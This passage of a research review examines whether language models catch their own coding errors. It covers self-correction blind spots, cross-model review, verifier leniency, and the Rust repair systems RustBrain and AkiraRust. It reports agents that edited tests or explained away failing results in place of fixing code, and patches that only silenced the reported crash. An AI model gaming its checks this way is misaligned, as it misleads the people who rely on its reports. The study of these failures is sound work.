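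The `git2` audits show two ways an audit can miss defects. It can miss some by chance. Of 51 defects that were not already public, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits, so running more audits should find more bugs. Agents can also overlook a whole category of defect. An unsafe function should come with documentation that says when it is safe to call, but neither model reported any new cases of inadequate safety documentation unless the instructions mentioned it. Repeating the audit with the same instructions would probably not have found them.

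### Replies from fuzzing and proof

A defender of the view can answer that a poor choice of test is easier to fix than a poor verdict. If five model reviewers disagree about `push_and_first`, someone has to decide which of them to believe. But if they each suggest a test instead, a single failure in Miri shows that the function is unsound, even if the other four tests pass. The source of the failing test doesn't need to be right very often or to understand the code.

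A fuzzer is one such source. Suppose it gives `push_and_first` vectors with room for ten elements and picks each vector's length at random from 0 to 10. On average, one vector in 11 will be full, so 30 attempts will include at least one full vector with probability 1 − (10/11)³⁰, or about 94%. In the made-up tasks, a fuzzer that triggers 60% of errors on every task lets errors escape on 4.2% of tasks. It does better than the generator's own tests, which trigger 83% of errors on an average task but do poorly on the tasks where the generator makes most of its errors.

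Jung and colleagues cite two tools, SyRust and Crabtree, that have found new bugs by generating programs that call a library and running them in Miri. But Miri is too slow for typical fuzzing, and fuzzing's random inputs may never reach a case as unusual as the one in Davidoff's image decoder. The `ssh2` bug also depends on a rule about the C library that isn't in the Rust function's signature. To find the bug, a tester would have to call the function twice and then use the first result.

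Model checking leaves fewer test values to choose. Wang and colleagues had a model turn existing tests into Kani harnesses by replacing fixed values with ones that can vary. If a test of `push_and_first` created a vector with room for ten elements, the harness could allow any capacity within a limit, including one that leaves the vector full. From 494 tests in nine libraries, they produced 294 harnesses and found six memory-safety bugs. Developers have fixed five of them. The harnesses still follow the order of calls in the original tests, so they don't check sequences that no test contains.

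A proof covers every input, but someone still has to state what to prove. A model could "prove" `push_and_first` correct by assuming that the vector has spare capacity. For soundness, however, Rust requires a safe function to work for every argument its signature allows, so if the proof needs an extra assumption, the author should have marked the function unsafe. Most other properties, such as whether a program computes the right tax, have no such rule, and the author's misunderstanding can end up in the specification.

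### Predictions for the four arrangements

If none of the reviewers runs anything, the outside-evidence view predicts fairly small differences between same-context, fresh-context and cross-model review. Each may find real bugs but can also accept a plausible explanation, such as the comment about x86.

The differences should be much larger between reviewers that run well-chosen tests and those that don't. A model that reviews its own code in the original conversation but has to test a full vector in Miri should catch the stale pointer more reliably than a different model that only reads the function. The shared-failure view predicts this only if the second model also tends to miss stale pointers.

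Reviewing code in a fresh session or with a different model should help mostly by suggesting different tests. If the reviewer chooses the same tests as the generator, its separate review should add little. Researchers could check this by giving every reviewer the same Miri results and seeing whether the differences between the review arrangements shrink.

On this view, an outside check's catch rate should depend on whether a test triggers the error, and hardly at all on how often the generator makes it. The view would be hard to defend if models caught as many of their own errors, with as few false alarms, by only reading the code as they did when they had to confirm each finding by running the code and seeing it fail.

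## Do models miss their own errors more often than other models' errors?

If the model that wrote `push_and_first` reviews it in a fresh session, the shared-failure view predicts that it will miss the stale pointer more often than an equally capable model with different tendencies would. The outside-evidence view predicts little difference between the two if neither reviewer runs anything.

Comparing miss rates does not settle this, because a model could miss its own error for at least three reasons.

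- Ownership: the model could find the error, but it treats the draft as its own finished work and doesn't check it.
- Missing knowledge: the gap that led the model to make the mistake also keeps it from seeing the mistake.
- Ability: the reviewer is too weak to catch errors this subtle, whoever made them.

Each cause has a different remedy. A new session or a request to check should help with ownership, a different model may have the missing knowledge, and a lack of ability calls for a stronger reviewer or a tool.

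### The same error in the model's words and in the user's

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of whose error it is by changing only where the error appears. In the simplest example, the answer given to 1 + 1 is 3. The model ends its turn without comment if the 3 is in its own reply, but replies that the answer is 2 if the 3 is in the user's message.

Tsui tested 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering. The material included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 solutions with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

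1 − (accuracy after the error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21 of the same 100 errors in its own reply.

Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both places. Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the model's wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the mistake, so it must prompt the model to use knowledge it already has. A fine-tuning result also supports this explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot on the test questions by 76%. Those questions were mostly mathematical, but more than 98% of the training examples were not about maths.

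Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows writers correcting themselves. In several common instruction datasets, the median example has no words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples have 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B, which can work with or without reasoning, recovered from errors in its own reply 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

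The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for code review. In Tsui's test, the model was partway through its own reply and nobody had asked it to check anything. A same-context review starts with a new message that asks for a check, which may prompt the model to correct itself much as adding "Wait" does. The figure may also be too high for code review because many coding agents use reasoning models.

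Inserted errors also differ from the errors a model makes by itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as outside text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models clearly knew enough to catch those errors, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and not used it.

The results are more hopeful for security flaws in code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had models write C and Python programs and used a solver to prove that some were vulnerable. They then returned 89 of the vulnerable programs to the models that had written them for a security review, and the models flagged 70 (78.7%). By comparison, telling models to write secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

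This suggests that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it when writing code. It also fits poorly with the conflict-detection view, which predicts that a model will overlook the errors it makes habitually. One of the most common flaws was a missing check for overflow when calculating how much memory to request, and none of the models avoided it consistently. But Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the analysis tool they used, did not measure how often a model repeated a flaw on the same task. They also gave the reviewers no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. And since no model reviewed another's code, the study did not test whether models find their own errors harder to catch than other models' errors.

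### Stronger writers make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer maths, knowledge and reasoning questions and judge one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the verifier, so shared tendencies may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Weak models' wrong answers often contained obvious faults, such as contradictions. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

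Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used a single verifier to check school maths answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The verifier, GPT-4o mini, missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those made by the 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions that may be hard for the verifier too, which could explain some of the rise.

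Zhou and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing models only on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong. They also found that harder problems mainly made verifiers worse at recognising right answers and had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. This is some evidence against the idea that writers and checkers fail together only because some tasks are hard for everyone.

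A stronger verifier can miss far fewer errors, but it may also reject correct answers. On harder maths questions, Rajput and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Greater ability doesn't always make a verifier more accurate. On the hard maths problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

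Both studies isolate ability, and they show why a direct comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors can mislead. Suppose a strong model and a weak model review each other's errors and their own, with these made-up miss rates:

| | Strong model's errors | Weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer | 40% | 10% |
| Weak reviewer | 67% | 25% |

Neither model has any particular trouble with its own errors. Both miss the strong model's errors more often because those errors are subtler, and this explains the whole pattern. The strong model misses its own errors four times as often as it misses the weak model's, which looks like a bias, while the weak model seems to have the opposite one. But the odds of a miss (the chance of missing an error divided by the chance of catching it) are six times as high on the strong model's errors for both reviewers. To find a real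 own-error effect, researchers need to have every model review every model's errors and then look for extra misses where the writer and reviewer are the same.

### When every model judges every model's errors

*Verification Mirage* tests this with six models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers in fresh sessions, without being told which model had produced them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The analysis estimated how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, then measured whether verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more often than those two factors would predict.

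The paper reports this tendency as an odds ratio, which ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models, so all six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' comparable errors. If a verifier would accept another model's error 50% of the time, a ratio of 2.32 means it would accept a comparable error of its own about 70% of the time, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

The fresh sessions rule out the conversational cue in Tsui's experiment, and the analysis adjusts for differences in ability, so the remaining explanation is something the writer and reviewer share. Both could lack the same knowledge, or a model might respond to its own style of answer. *Verification Mirage* does not identify the mechanism.

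To test whether verifiers favour their own answers in general, the researchers repeated the comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the verifiers' preference for their own answers was 7 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4 but about zero for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test. MedGemma seems to favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. A preference for its own style could explain this, but so could accepting whatever it would have answered itself.

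In another test, the model solved the problem again without seeing its earlier wrong answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate regrading of 1,503 cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Seeing the earlier answer therefore can't be the main reason for most of these errors, since they came back when it was hidden. But no second model tried the same questions in this test, so some may have been hard for all six models.

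### Testing one distinction

The repair proposed in *Verification Mirage*, called MirageCheck, replaces the general question "is this answer right?" with a specific test. It applies to answers that the verifier has already accepted, and uses the same model throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the draft, which gives a rival answer.
2. Without seeing the image, it writes a neutral question that would separate the two answers. If one says the left lung and the other the right, the question might be which side a shadow is on.
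3. In a new session, it looks at the image and answers the neutral question without seeing either answer.
4. It then matches this observation to the two answers, which appear in random order and without labels. The draft stands only if the observation supports it.

Across the five sets of questions, MirageCheck reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%. The published averages imply that it also reduced the share of right answers accepted, from about 84% to 62%. The verifier became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also much stricter. On the hardest set, MedXpert-QA, it became stricter without getting any better at telling them apart.

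A small experiment in the same paper suggests that evidence helps only when it is relevant to the claim being checked. Five models judged claims about whether a region was to the left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct 48% of the time without help, 57% when they were told the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when they were told the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant. A clean Miri run on a vector with spare capacity is also accurate evidence that doesn't settle the question.

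These effects may not be the same size for code. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and judged their own answers only slightly better than chance. In a smaller comparison, they accepted far fewer wrong answers about ordinary images than about medical ones.

The method should suit code well. For `push_and_first`, Miri can run the code to check whether `p` still points to live memory after a push onto a full vector, so the model doesn't have to make that observation itself. But if the model's rival answer contains the same stale pointer, there is no disagreement to turn into a test.

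### Two models review each other's Python

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on code, in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed both sets in new sessions. The reviewers couldn't run code, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

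| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's errors than GPT-5.5 did, as the shared-failure view predicts. But Claude was also the stronger programmer, so its ability could explain the difference. Reviews of Claude's drafts should help to separate the two causes, because there the outside reviewer, GPT-5.5, is the weaker model. Each model fixed three of Claude's ten wrong drafts. If ability alone mattered, Claude should have fixed more, so it may have been worse at finding its own errors, though ten drafts are far too few to establish that.

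The results also limit how serious an own-error effect could be. GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own wrong drafts without running any code. Xiang and colleagues did not compare the reviews with fresh attempts at the same problems, so some of these fixes may have come from having a second try.

Each reviewer also broke correct drafts about twice as often when the other model had written them, so a model's preference for its own work helps somewhat when that work is correct. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke so many correct ones that the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%.

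### What a mixed pair of reviewers adds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 10 pieces of code, 10 tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in the original conversation and in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

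In the headline comparison, two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but it could come largely from GPT-5.4's ability, so it doesn't show that two different models are better than two equally good reviews by one model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant.

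The two models also missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. Claude missed 94 errors in its review and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54, but they shared 65, which is the positive covariance that the shared-failure view describes.

The size of the gain is uncertain for other reasons. The three fresh Claude reviews of the whole set found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used the best of them. An automatic matcher scored the findings, partly by looking for Korean keywords. In that run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the matcher may have undercounted the errors it found.

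Given only the code, a fresh review by Claude had the highest score of any reviewer, counting both errors found and false alarms. The experiment can't test whether models miss their own errors more often, so this score isn't evidence against that effect. Claude planted these errors on request, presumably knowing they were errors, rather than making them while trying to write correct code.

In Song's experiment, Claude found on average 28.3% of the errors when reviewing in the original conversation and 27.1% in a fresh session, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. The errors came from other sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in their defence. The experiment therefore mainly shows that reviewers find partly different errors, and it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership or of missing knowledge.

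### Tests that repeat the mistake

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studies natural errors. Coding agents wrote programs for engineering calculations, such as how a metal bar deforms under load, and could test and revise them before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

In 71 of these, or 28.5%, the agent's code and its reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. Comparing the program with the expected results more carefully would not have helped, because both contained the same mistake.

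Other weaknesses were more common. In 73% of the failures, the tests left out relevant cases, and in 70% the agent relied on checks too general to establish that the numbers were right. In another 12%, the agent saw a discrepancy but changed the test or explained away its result instead of fixing the code, which is a failure of override.

These percentages describe failed submissions, so they don't show how often agents miss their own errors. The categories also required some judgement, since three language models classified each case and a fourth had to settle 145 of the 249. Because the agents tested their code in the conversation where they wrote it, the study doesn't show whether they missed errors because the code was their own or because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. It does show that running code is not enough to catch an error if the expected result comes from the same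 misunderstanding as the code.

Hamdi and colleagues also assigned coding and testing to different models. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 6 of 85 submissions failed. With the roles reversed, 10 failed. Both rates are low, but no model was paired with itself, so the benefit could come from separating the roles, from the extra testing or from using two models.

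Skill at writing code was also a poor predictor of skill at testing it. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, the highest rate among 15 models. But only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's.

### Which predictions survive

None of these studies used unsafe Rust, and I found no test in which several models review each other's unsafe Rust, though one may exist. The evidence on `push_and_first` is therefore indirect.

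The default-interventionist, conflict-detection and shared-failure views predict that same-context review will do worst. Tsui's results support this for models that don't reason at length and haven't been asked to check their work. For reasoning models, the effect was small or absent. A conversation in which the generator has defended a mistake it made naturally could still mislead a reviewer, but none of these experiments compares review in such a conversation with review in a fresh session.

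The shared-failure view predicts that a model reviewing its own work in a fresh session will miss many of its habitual errors, and the results on medical images support this. On the default-interventionist view, those results could arise because each model judges its own answers more favourably from the start. But that bias remained after the analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency, so this explanation differs little from the claim that writer and checker share failures. GPT-5.5's success in fixing its own Python doesn't fit an extreme version of the shared-failure view, on which reviews by the same model are nearly useless.

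The conflict-detection view predicts more specifically that a model will catch an error less often if it makes that error more consistently. No study here measured both consistency and catch rate on the same tasks. The repeated errors on medical images fit the prediction, but the security reviews suggest that models can recognise flaws they often fail to avoid.

When two possible reviewers differ greatly in ability, the more capable one currently seems the better choice, even if it wrote the code. A weaker outside reviewer made Claude's Python worse. When the two are similar in ability, models' tendency to miss their own errors more often is a reason to choose the one that did not write the code.

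The outside-evidence view predicts only small differences between reviewers that don't run anything. Song's single reviews mostly fit this prediction, but the large odds ratios on medical images and the damage GPT-5.5 did to Claude's code do not. The engineering programs better support the view's claim that blind spots can carry over into the tests. Miri avoids part of that problem because an agent looking for undefined behaviour has to choose a test but doesn't have to calculate an expected result.

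## Does slow thinking or the Miri tool do the work in Rust repair systems?

RustBrain and AkiraRust both repair undefined behaviour in Rust by combining "fast and slow thinking" by language models with reports from Miri. A successful repair could result from the extra thinking, the information from Miri, or simply having several attempts.

### How RustBrain repairs an error

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe RustBrain in *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience*. They take the idea of fast and slow thinking from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and argue that language models have something like the fast kind but lack the slow kind. RustBrain is meant to supply it, and works as follows:

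1. Miri runs the program. If it reports no undefined behaviour, RustBrain outputs "pass" and stops.
2. If Miri reports an error, one model call extracts features of the code, and another drafts several repairs. This is the fast thinking.
3. RustBrain splits each repair into steps and gives them to agents, which are model calls with specialised instructions. One agent replaces unsafe operations with safe ones, one adds assertions, and one changes the code's logic. Another can look up stored repairs of similar code.
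4. Miri counts the errors as the agents work, and RustBrain returns to the version with the fewest. If the count goes from 3 to 1 and then to 5, the next change starts from the version with one error.
5. RustBrain rates each result by whether it passes Miri, whether it keeps the program's meaning, and how much it cost. The ratings feed into later drafts.

The paper calls steps 3 to 5 slow thinking, but counting each version's errors and keeping the one with the fewest don't require a model to think.

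RustBrain is default-interventionist overall, because the original code stands unless something prompts a closer look. In people, that prompt is thought to be a weak feeling of rightness. In RustBrain it is a report from Miri, so the model never has to detect a problem itself. But if the only test of `push_and_first` uses a vector with spare capacity, RustBrain outputs "pass" before any slow thinking begins. Jiang and colleagues say that errors Miri doesn't detect are outside the scope of their work.

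### How AkiraRust decides when to go back

*AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later system of the same name from an overlapping team. The system is a finite-state machine, so it is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows rules for moving between them. Most of the states are repair agents like RustBrain's. Each agent has a fast mode, which applies a familiar fix, and a slow mode, which works through the code step by step. The remaining states include rollback, success and failure.

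After each change, AkiraRust calculates an error score. It sorts the problems it finds into five types: unchecked operations, global objects, interoperability, low-level control and concurrency. If *f*ᵢ(*t*) is the amount of type *i* after step *t*, the score is

*E*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *g*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*t*)).

The weight *w*ᵢ depends on how frequent and severe that type has been in past repairs. The function *g*ᵢ smooths the signal over time, so the score reflects how long a problem has persisted. AkiraRust rolls back if the score jumps sharply or passes a threshold. If the score settles, it tests whether the repair keeps the program's intended meaning.

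Suppose that in one pass with `push_and_first`, unchecked operations have a weight of 0.6, low-level control has a weight of 0.4, the threshold is 1, and there is no smoothing.

1. A test passes a full vector, and Miri reports the stale read. AkiraRust counts it as one unchecked operation, so the score is 0.6.
2. A model call chooses the modification agent in fast mode. The agent rearranges the pointers badly and leaves two unchecked operations and one low-level error. The score rises to 1.6, so AkiraRust rolls back.
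3. The model call then chooses the replacement agent in slow mode. The agent removes the pointer and reads `v[0]` after the push, and the score falls to 0.
4. An agent called TestGenAgent writes tests of the function's behaviour. If the repair passes, AkiraRust accepts it. Otherwise the search continues until it reaches a limit on the number of moves.

Jiang and colleagues say in one place that a rollback returns to the initial code and in another that it returns to the version with the lowest score. In this example, the initial code is the version with the lowest score.

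*AkiraRust* cites De Neys to support its claim that language models have fast and slow modes of thinking, although his theory is about people. Its error score, *E*, measures how faulty the code appears to be, whereas his measure of uncertainty, *U*, depends on how close in strength the reasoner's two competing intuitions are. Two models that wrote the same stale pointer would get the same *E*, even if one wrote it without hesitation and the other nearly wrote the safe version.

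### Passing Miri and keeping the meaning

Both papers report how many repaired programs pass Miri and how many also do what the programmer intended. The test programs in both papers come from Miri's own test suite.

| System | Passes Miri | Meaning judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| RustBrain with GPT-4, no stored repairs | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| RustBrain with GPT-4 and stored repairs | 94.3% | 80.4% |
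| GPT-5 alone | 75% | 25–50% (typical range for three models alone) |
| AkiraRust | 100% | about 92% |

RustBrain without stored repairs improved on GPT-4 alone by 25% to 35%. With Claude 3.5, the gains over the model alone were 17% for passing Miri and 20% for acceptable meaning. AkiraRust scored about 85% to 95% for meaning across GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5.

In RustBrain's better configuration, 13.9 of every 94.3 repairs that passed Miri were unacceptable in meaning, or about 15%. Here is one way this could happen with `push_and_first`:

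```rust
pub fn push_and_first(v: &mut Vec<i32>, x: i32) -> i32 {
    let first = v[0];
    v.push(x);
    first
}
```

This version has no undefined behaviour and returns the right number for a full vector of four elements. But if the vector is empty, the program stops with an error at `v[0]`, when it should return the new element. Miri cannot check whether the function returns what it was supposed to.

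Sometimes even the code isn't enough to determine the correct repair. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a program that allocates memory with one alignment and frees it with another. Changing either value would remove the error, but which change is right depends on what the programmer intended.

The stored repairs raised the share of repairs that passed Miri by about 4 percentage points and the share with acceptable meaning by about 10. Without them, 22% of the repairs that passed Miri had unacceptable meaning. This fits Stanovich's point that thinking can't replace a missing rule, although the gain could also come from stored repairs that closely resemble the test programs.

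*AkiraRust* also reports that its system performs about equally well on meaning as Thetis-Lathe, which repairs code from fixed templates. Jiang and colleagues object that templates fail on errors outside their predefined patterns. That is a fair reason to want a more flexible system, but because the two systems perform about equally well on this test set, the results can't show that flexible thinking is needed.

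The comparison with earlier model-based tools is less clear. The paper reports that AkiraRust's repairs had the right meaning 15% more often than those of RustAssistant, an older repair tool, and 50% more often than RustBrain's. The two names appear to be swapped, since AkiraRust's 92% is about 15% higher than RustBrain's 80.4%. The papers also use different tests of meaning. RustBrain's repairs were compared with developers' repairs, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge involved some subjectivity, while TestGenAgent judged AkiraRust's.

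### When the slow mode helps

The most direct evidence about slow thinking comes from a preliminary experiment in *AkiraRust*. Jiang and colleagues took 100 defects from the Rust library and open-source projects, graded their complexity from 1 to 5 by code length and experienced engineers' judgement, and compared repairs in the two modes.

On simple defects, fast mode succeeded 92% of the time with few iterations, while slow mode sometimes reasoned too much and added redundant or invented code. On complex defects, slow mode was more accurate, while fast mode needed repeated attempts that more than tripled the cost. So longer thinking seems to help, at least on harder repairs.

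But both modes were used to write repairs, so this is evidence that slow thinking makes a better generator. It doesn't show whether slow thinking makes a better verifier, which the default-interventionist view requires. The results also match Evans and Stanovich's warning against treating fast answers as wrong and slow ones as right.

Another experiment varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. High-temperature runs produced more faulty intermediate code but also more successful repairs. Adding rollback reduced the faults and the number of agent calls, and made the repairs more accurate. The model could apparently generate useful repairs, but it needed the error score to separate them from the bad ones.

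Jiang and colleagues also followed one complex case. AkiraRust repaired it with 7 agent calls, compared with 23 for RustBrain. Without rollback, AkiraRust kept building on faulty code until it reached its limit and failed. The researchers chose the case as a representative example, so it shows how rollback can help but not how often it does.

### How reliable is TestGenAgent?

TestGenAgent tries to judge whether a repair does what the programmer wanted. It summarises the code, infers which parts a repair might change, and works out how the program should behave. It then writes several variants of the repair and a set of unit tests. It accepts the repair if at least one variant passes all the tests.

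Jiang and colleagues report the agent's accuracy as 85%. Their table gives these results for every 100 cases:

| | TestGenAgent raised an alarm | TestGenAgent passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 78 | 10 |
| Correct | 5 | 7 |

TestGenAgent passed 17 cases, but 10 of them (59%) were faulty. An agent that flagged every case would have been right 88% of the time, slightly more often than TestGenAgent.

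In the sample, 88 of the 100 cases were faulty. TestGenAgent missed 10 of these (11%) and rejected 5 of the 12 correct ones (42%), so 10 of the 17 cases it passed, or 59%, were faulty. That share is high largely because so much of the sample was faulty, and it doesn't mean that 59% of AkiraRust's accepted repairs are faulty. At the same error rates, if only 20% of a set of repairs were faulty, about 5% of those TestGenAgent passed would be faulty.

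The rates might change, though, because repairs that reach TestGenAgent late in the process have already passed Miri, so their remaining faults may be subtler. The 42% figure is also imprecise because it depends on the small share of cases that were correct.

A more serious problem is that TestGenAgent both helps decide when AkiraRust stops and produces the headline score of 92%. If TestGenAgent rejects 42% of correct repairs, testing each final repair once would give a score of at most 58%, even if every repair were correct. The sample and the final evaluation must therefore differ in some way.

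AkiraRust may get several chances to pass the agent's check. The paper doesn't give the number, but as an illustration, suppose it gets three independent chances at the rates in the table. A correct repair would then pass at least once with probability 1 − (5/12)³, or 93%, and a faulty one with probability 1 − (78/88)³, or 30%. A loop can therefore achieve a high score partly by continuing until a repair passes its own check. The true share of repairs that keep the program's meaning could be higher or lower than 92%.

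The perfect Miri score has a similar weakness, because AkiraRust uses Miri's reports to guide each repair and then counts how many repairs pass Miri. The score shows that the system can remove the errors Miri reports, but not that the repaired functions are sound.

### Three missing comparisons, and a simpler one

To separate the contributions of Miri and slow thinking, an experiment has to remove one while keeping the other. Comparing AkiraRust with GPT-5 alone doesn't do this, because AkiraRust adds specialised agents, stored experience, two thinking modes, rollback and repeated attempts all at once.

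Repeated attempts might explain much of the gain in passing Miri. GPT-5 alone produced a passing repair 75% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 75% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four would pass is 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6%. The real figure would be lower because failures probably cluster on difficult programs. Still, the natural baseline is GPT-5 with Miri's report and the same number of attempts, but without the fast and slow modes.

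A run without Miri would show how much the agents can do by themselves. They would lose the location of the error, among other things. *RUSTMIZAN*, the study of known Rust vulnerabilities, suggests that this matters. It scores how well a model identifies the faulty lines from 0 to 100, counting both the lines it misses and those it wrongly marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.9 when it received the whole library and 39.4 when it received only the vulnerable function and the code needed to compile it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 16.6 to 41.3. Miri points to a line, so it may spare the repair agents the part of the task that is hardest for models.

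However, in audits by Momeu and Sen, newer models found real undefined behaviour without running a tool. A current model might therefore do much better without Miri than GPT-4 would have. We can't tell from either repair paper, because both systems include Miri.

The second missing comparison would use a different model as the checker. The same model may both write a repair and, as TestGenAgent, infer what the programmer meant. If it misunderstands the program, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding, as the engineering tests studied by Hamdi and colleagues did. If each model was in effect checking its own repairs, that could also explain why AkiraRust's scores differ so little between GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5.

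The third is a test on code from outside Miri's test suite. The suite's programs with undefined behaviour mostly exist to check that Miri reports it, so their errors are unusually easy for Miri to catch. Many are also short and do little except break a rule, which makes their intended meaning hard to define. And because the suite is public, models may have seen it in training. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 25% of agents' repairs to known C and C++ vulnerabilities were extremely similar to the developers' historical fixes.

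### What later repair systems add

Some later studies remove one component at a time, though none makes these comparisons for undefined behaviour in Rust. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tested an agent that repairs security flaws. The full agent succeeded in 46 cases, compared with 30 when it lacked its store of knowledge about vulnerabilities. Removing the loop that revises a repair after feedback had the largest effect, and the reported improvement of 76.92% implies that 26 cases succeeded without it. However, the agent made only one attempt without the loop, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of feedback from the value of trying again.

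*Req2Rust* (2026) describes a system that translates C++ projects into Rust. Without the component that checks whether the translation behaves as intended, all seven projects still compiled, but the share of tests they passed fell from 91.9% to 28.1%. Removing the component that reduces unsafe code left the test results unchanged but raised the share of unsafe code from about 1.8% to 5%. Each component improved the property it targeted, and successful compilation did little to ensure correct behaviour.

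Repairs to real Rust bugs can also stop an error without keeping the intended behaviour. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 25 bugs from 23 Rust projects, including memory and logic errors. Its repairs stopped the known failure and passed the project's existing tests in 84% of cases, but only 56% passed the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. A third of the repairs that seemed to work therefore failed the developers' tests.

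Some of those repairs may have been acceptable, because a developer's test can be too narrow. But the gap persisted with a stronger model. Across all 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the known failure 90.2% of the time, and about a third of those repairs still failed the developers' tests.

In an experiment on the 62 Go bugs, giving the model a program that triggered the failure raised the share of repairs that stopped the failure from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%, so the model used this outside evidence mainly to fix the case it was shown.

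Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in C and C++. Their three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When tested on further crashing inputs, their success fell to between 75% and 82%, and when the program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs, it fell to about half. Larger budgets didn't solve the problem, since performance levelled off well before five times the normal budget.

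The mistakes often came from treating the place where the program crashed as the place where it went wrong. In one case, the Ruby compiler mruby packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped that crash but left the packing error. This resembles attribute substitution, as if the agent had answered "how can I stop this report?" instead of "what is wrong with this program?".

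Crustify, Momeu and colleagues' system for wrapping C libraries, comes closer to combining several kinds of check. Its agents run tests under Miri and other tools before separate agents review the code. The reviewers fixed defects that had survived the first agents' tests. They can also use a different model, but the defect counts don't show whether it would find more than the same model, because the experiments mainly used Claude Opus 5.5.

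### What the four views can claim

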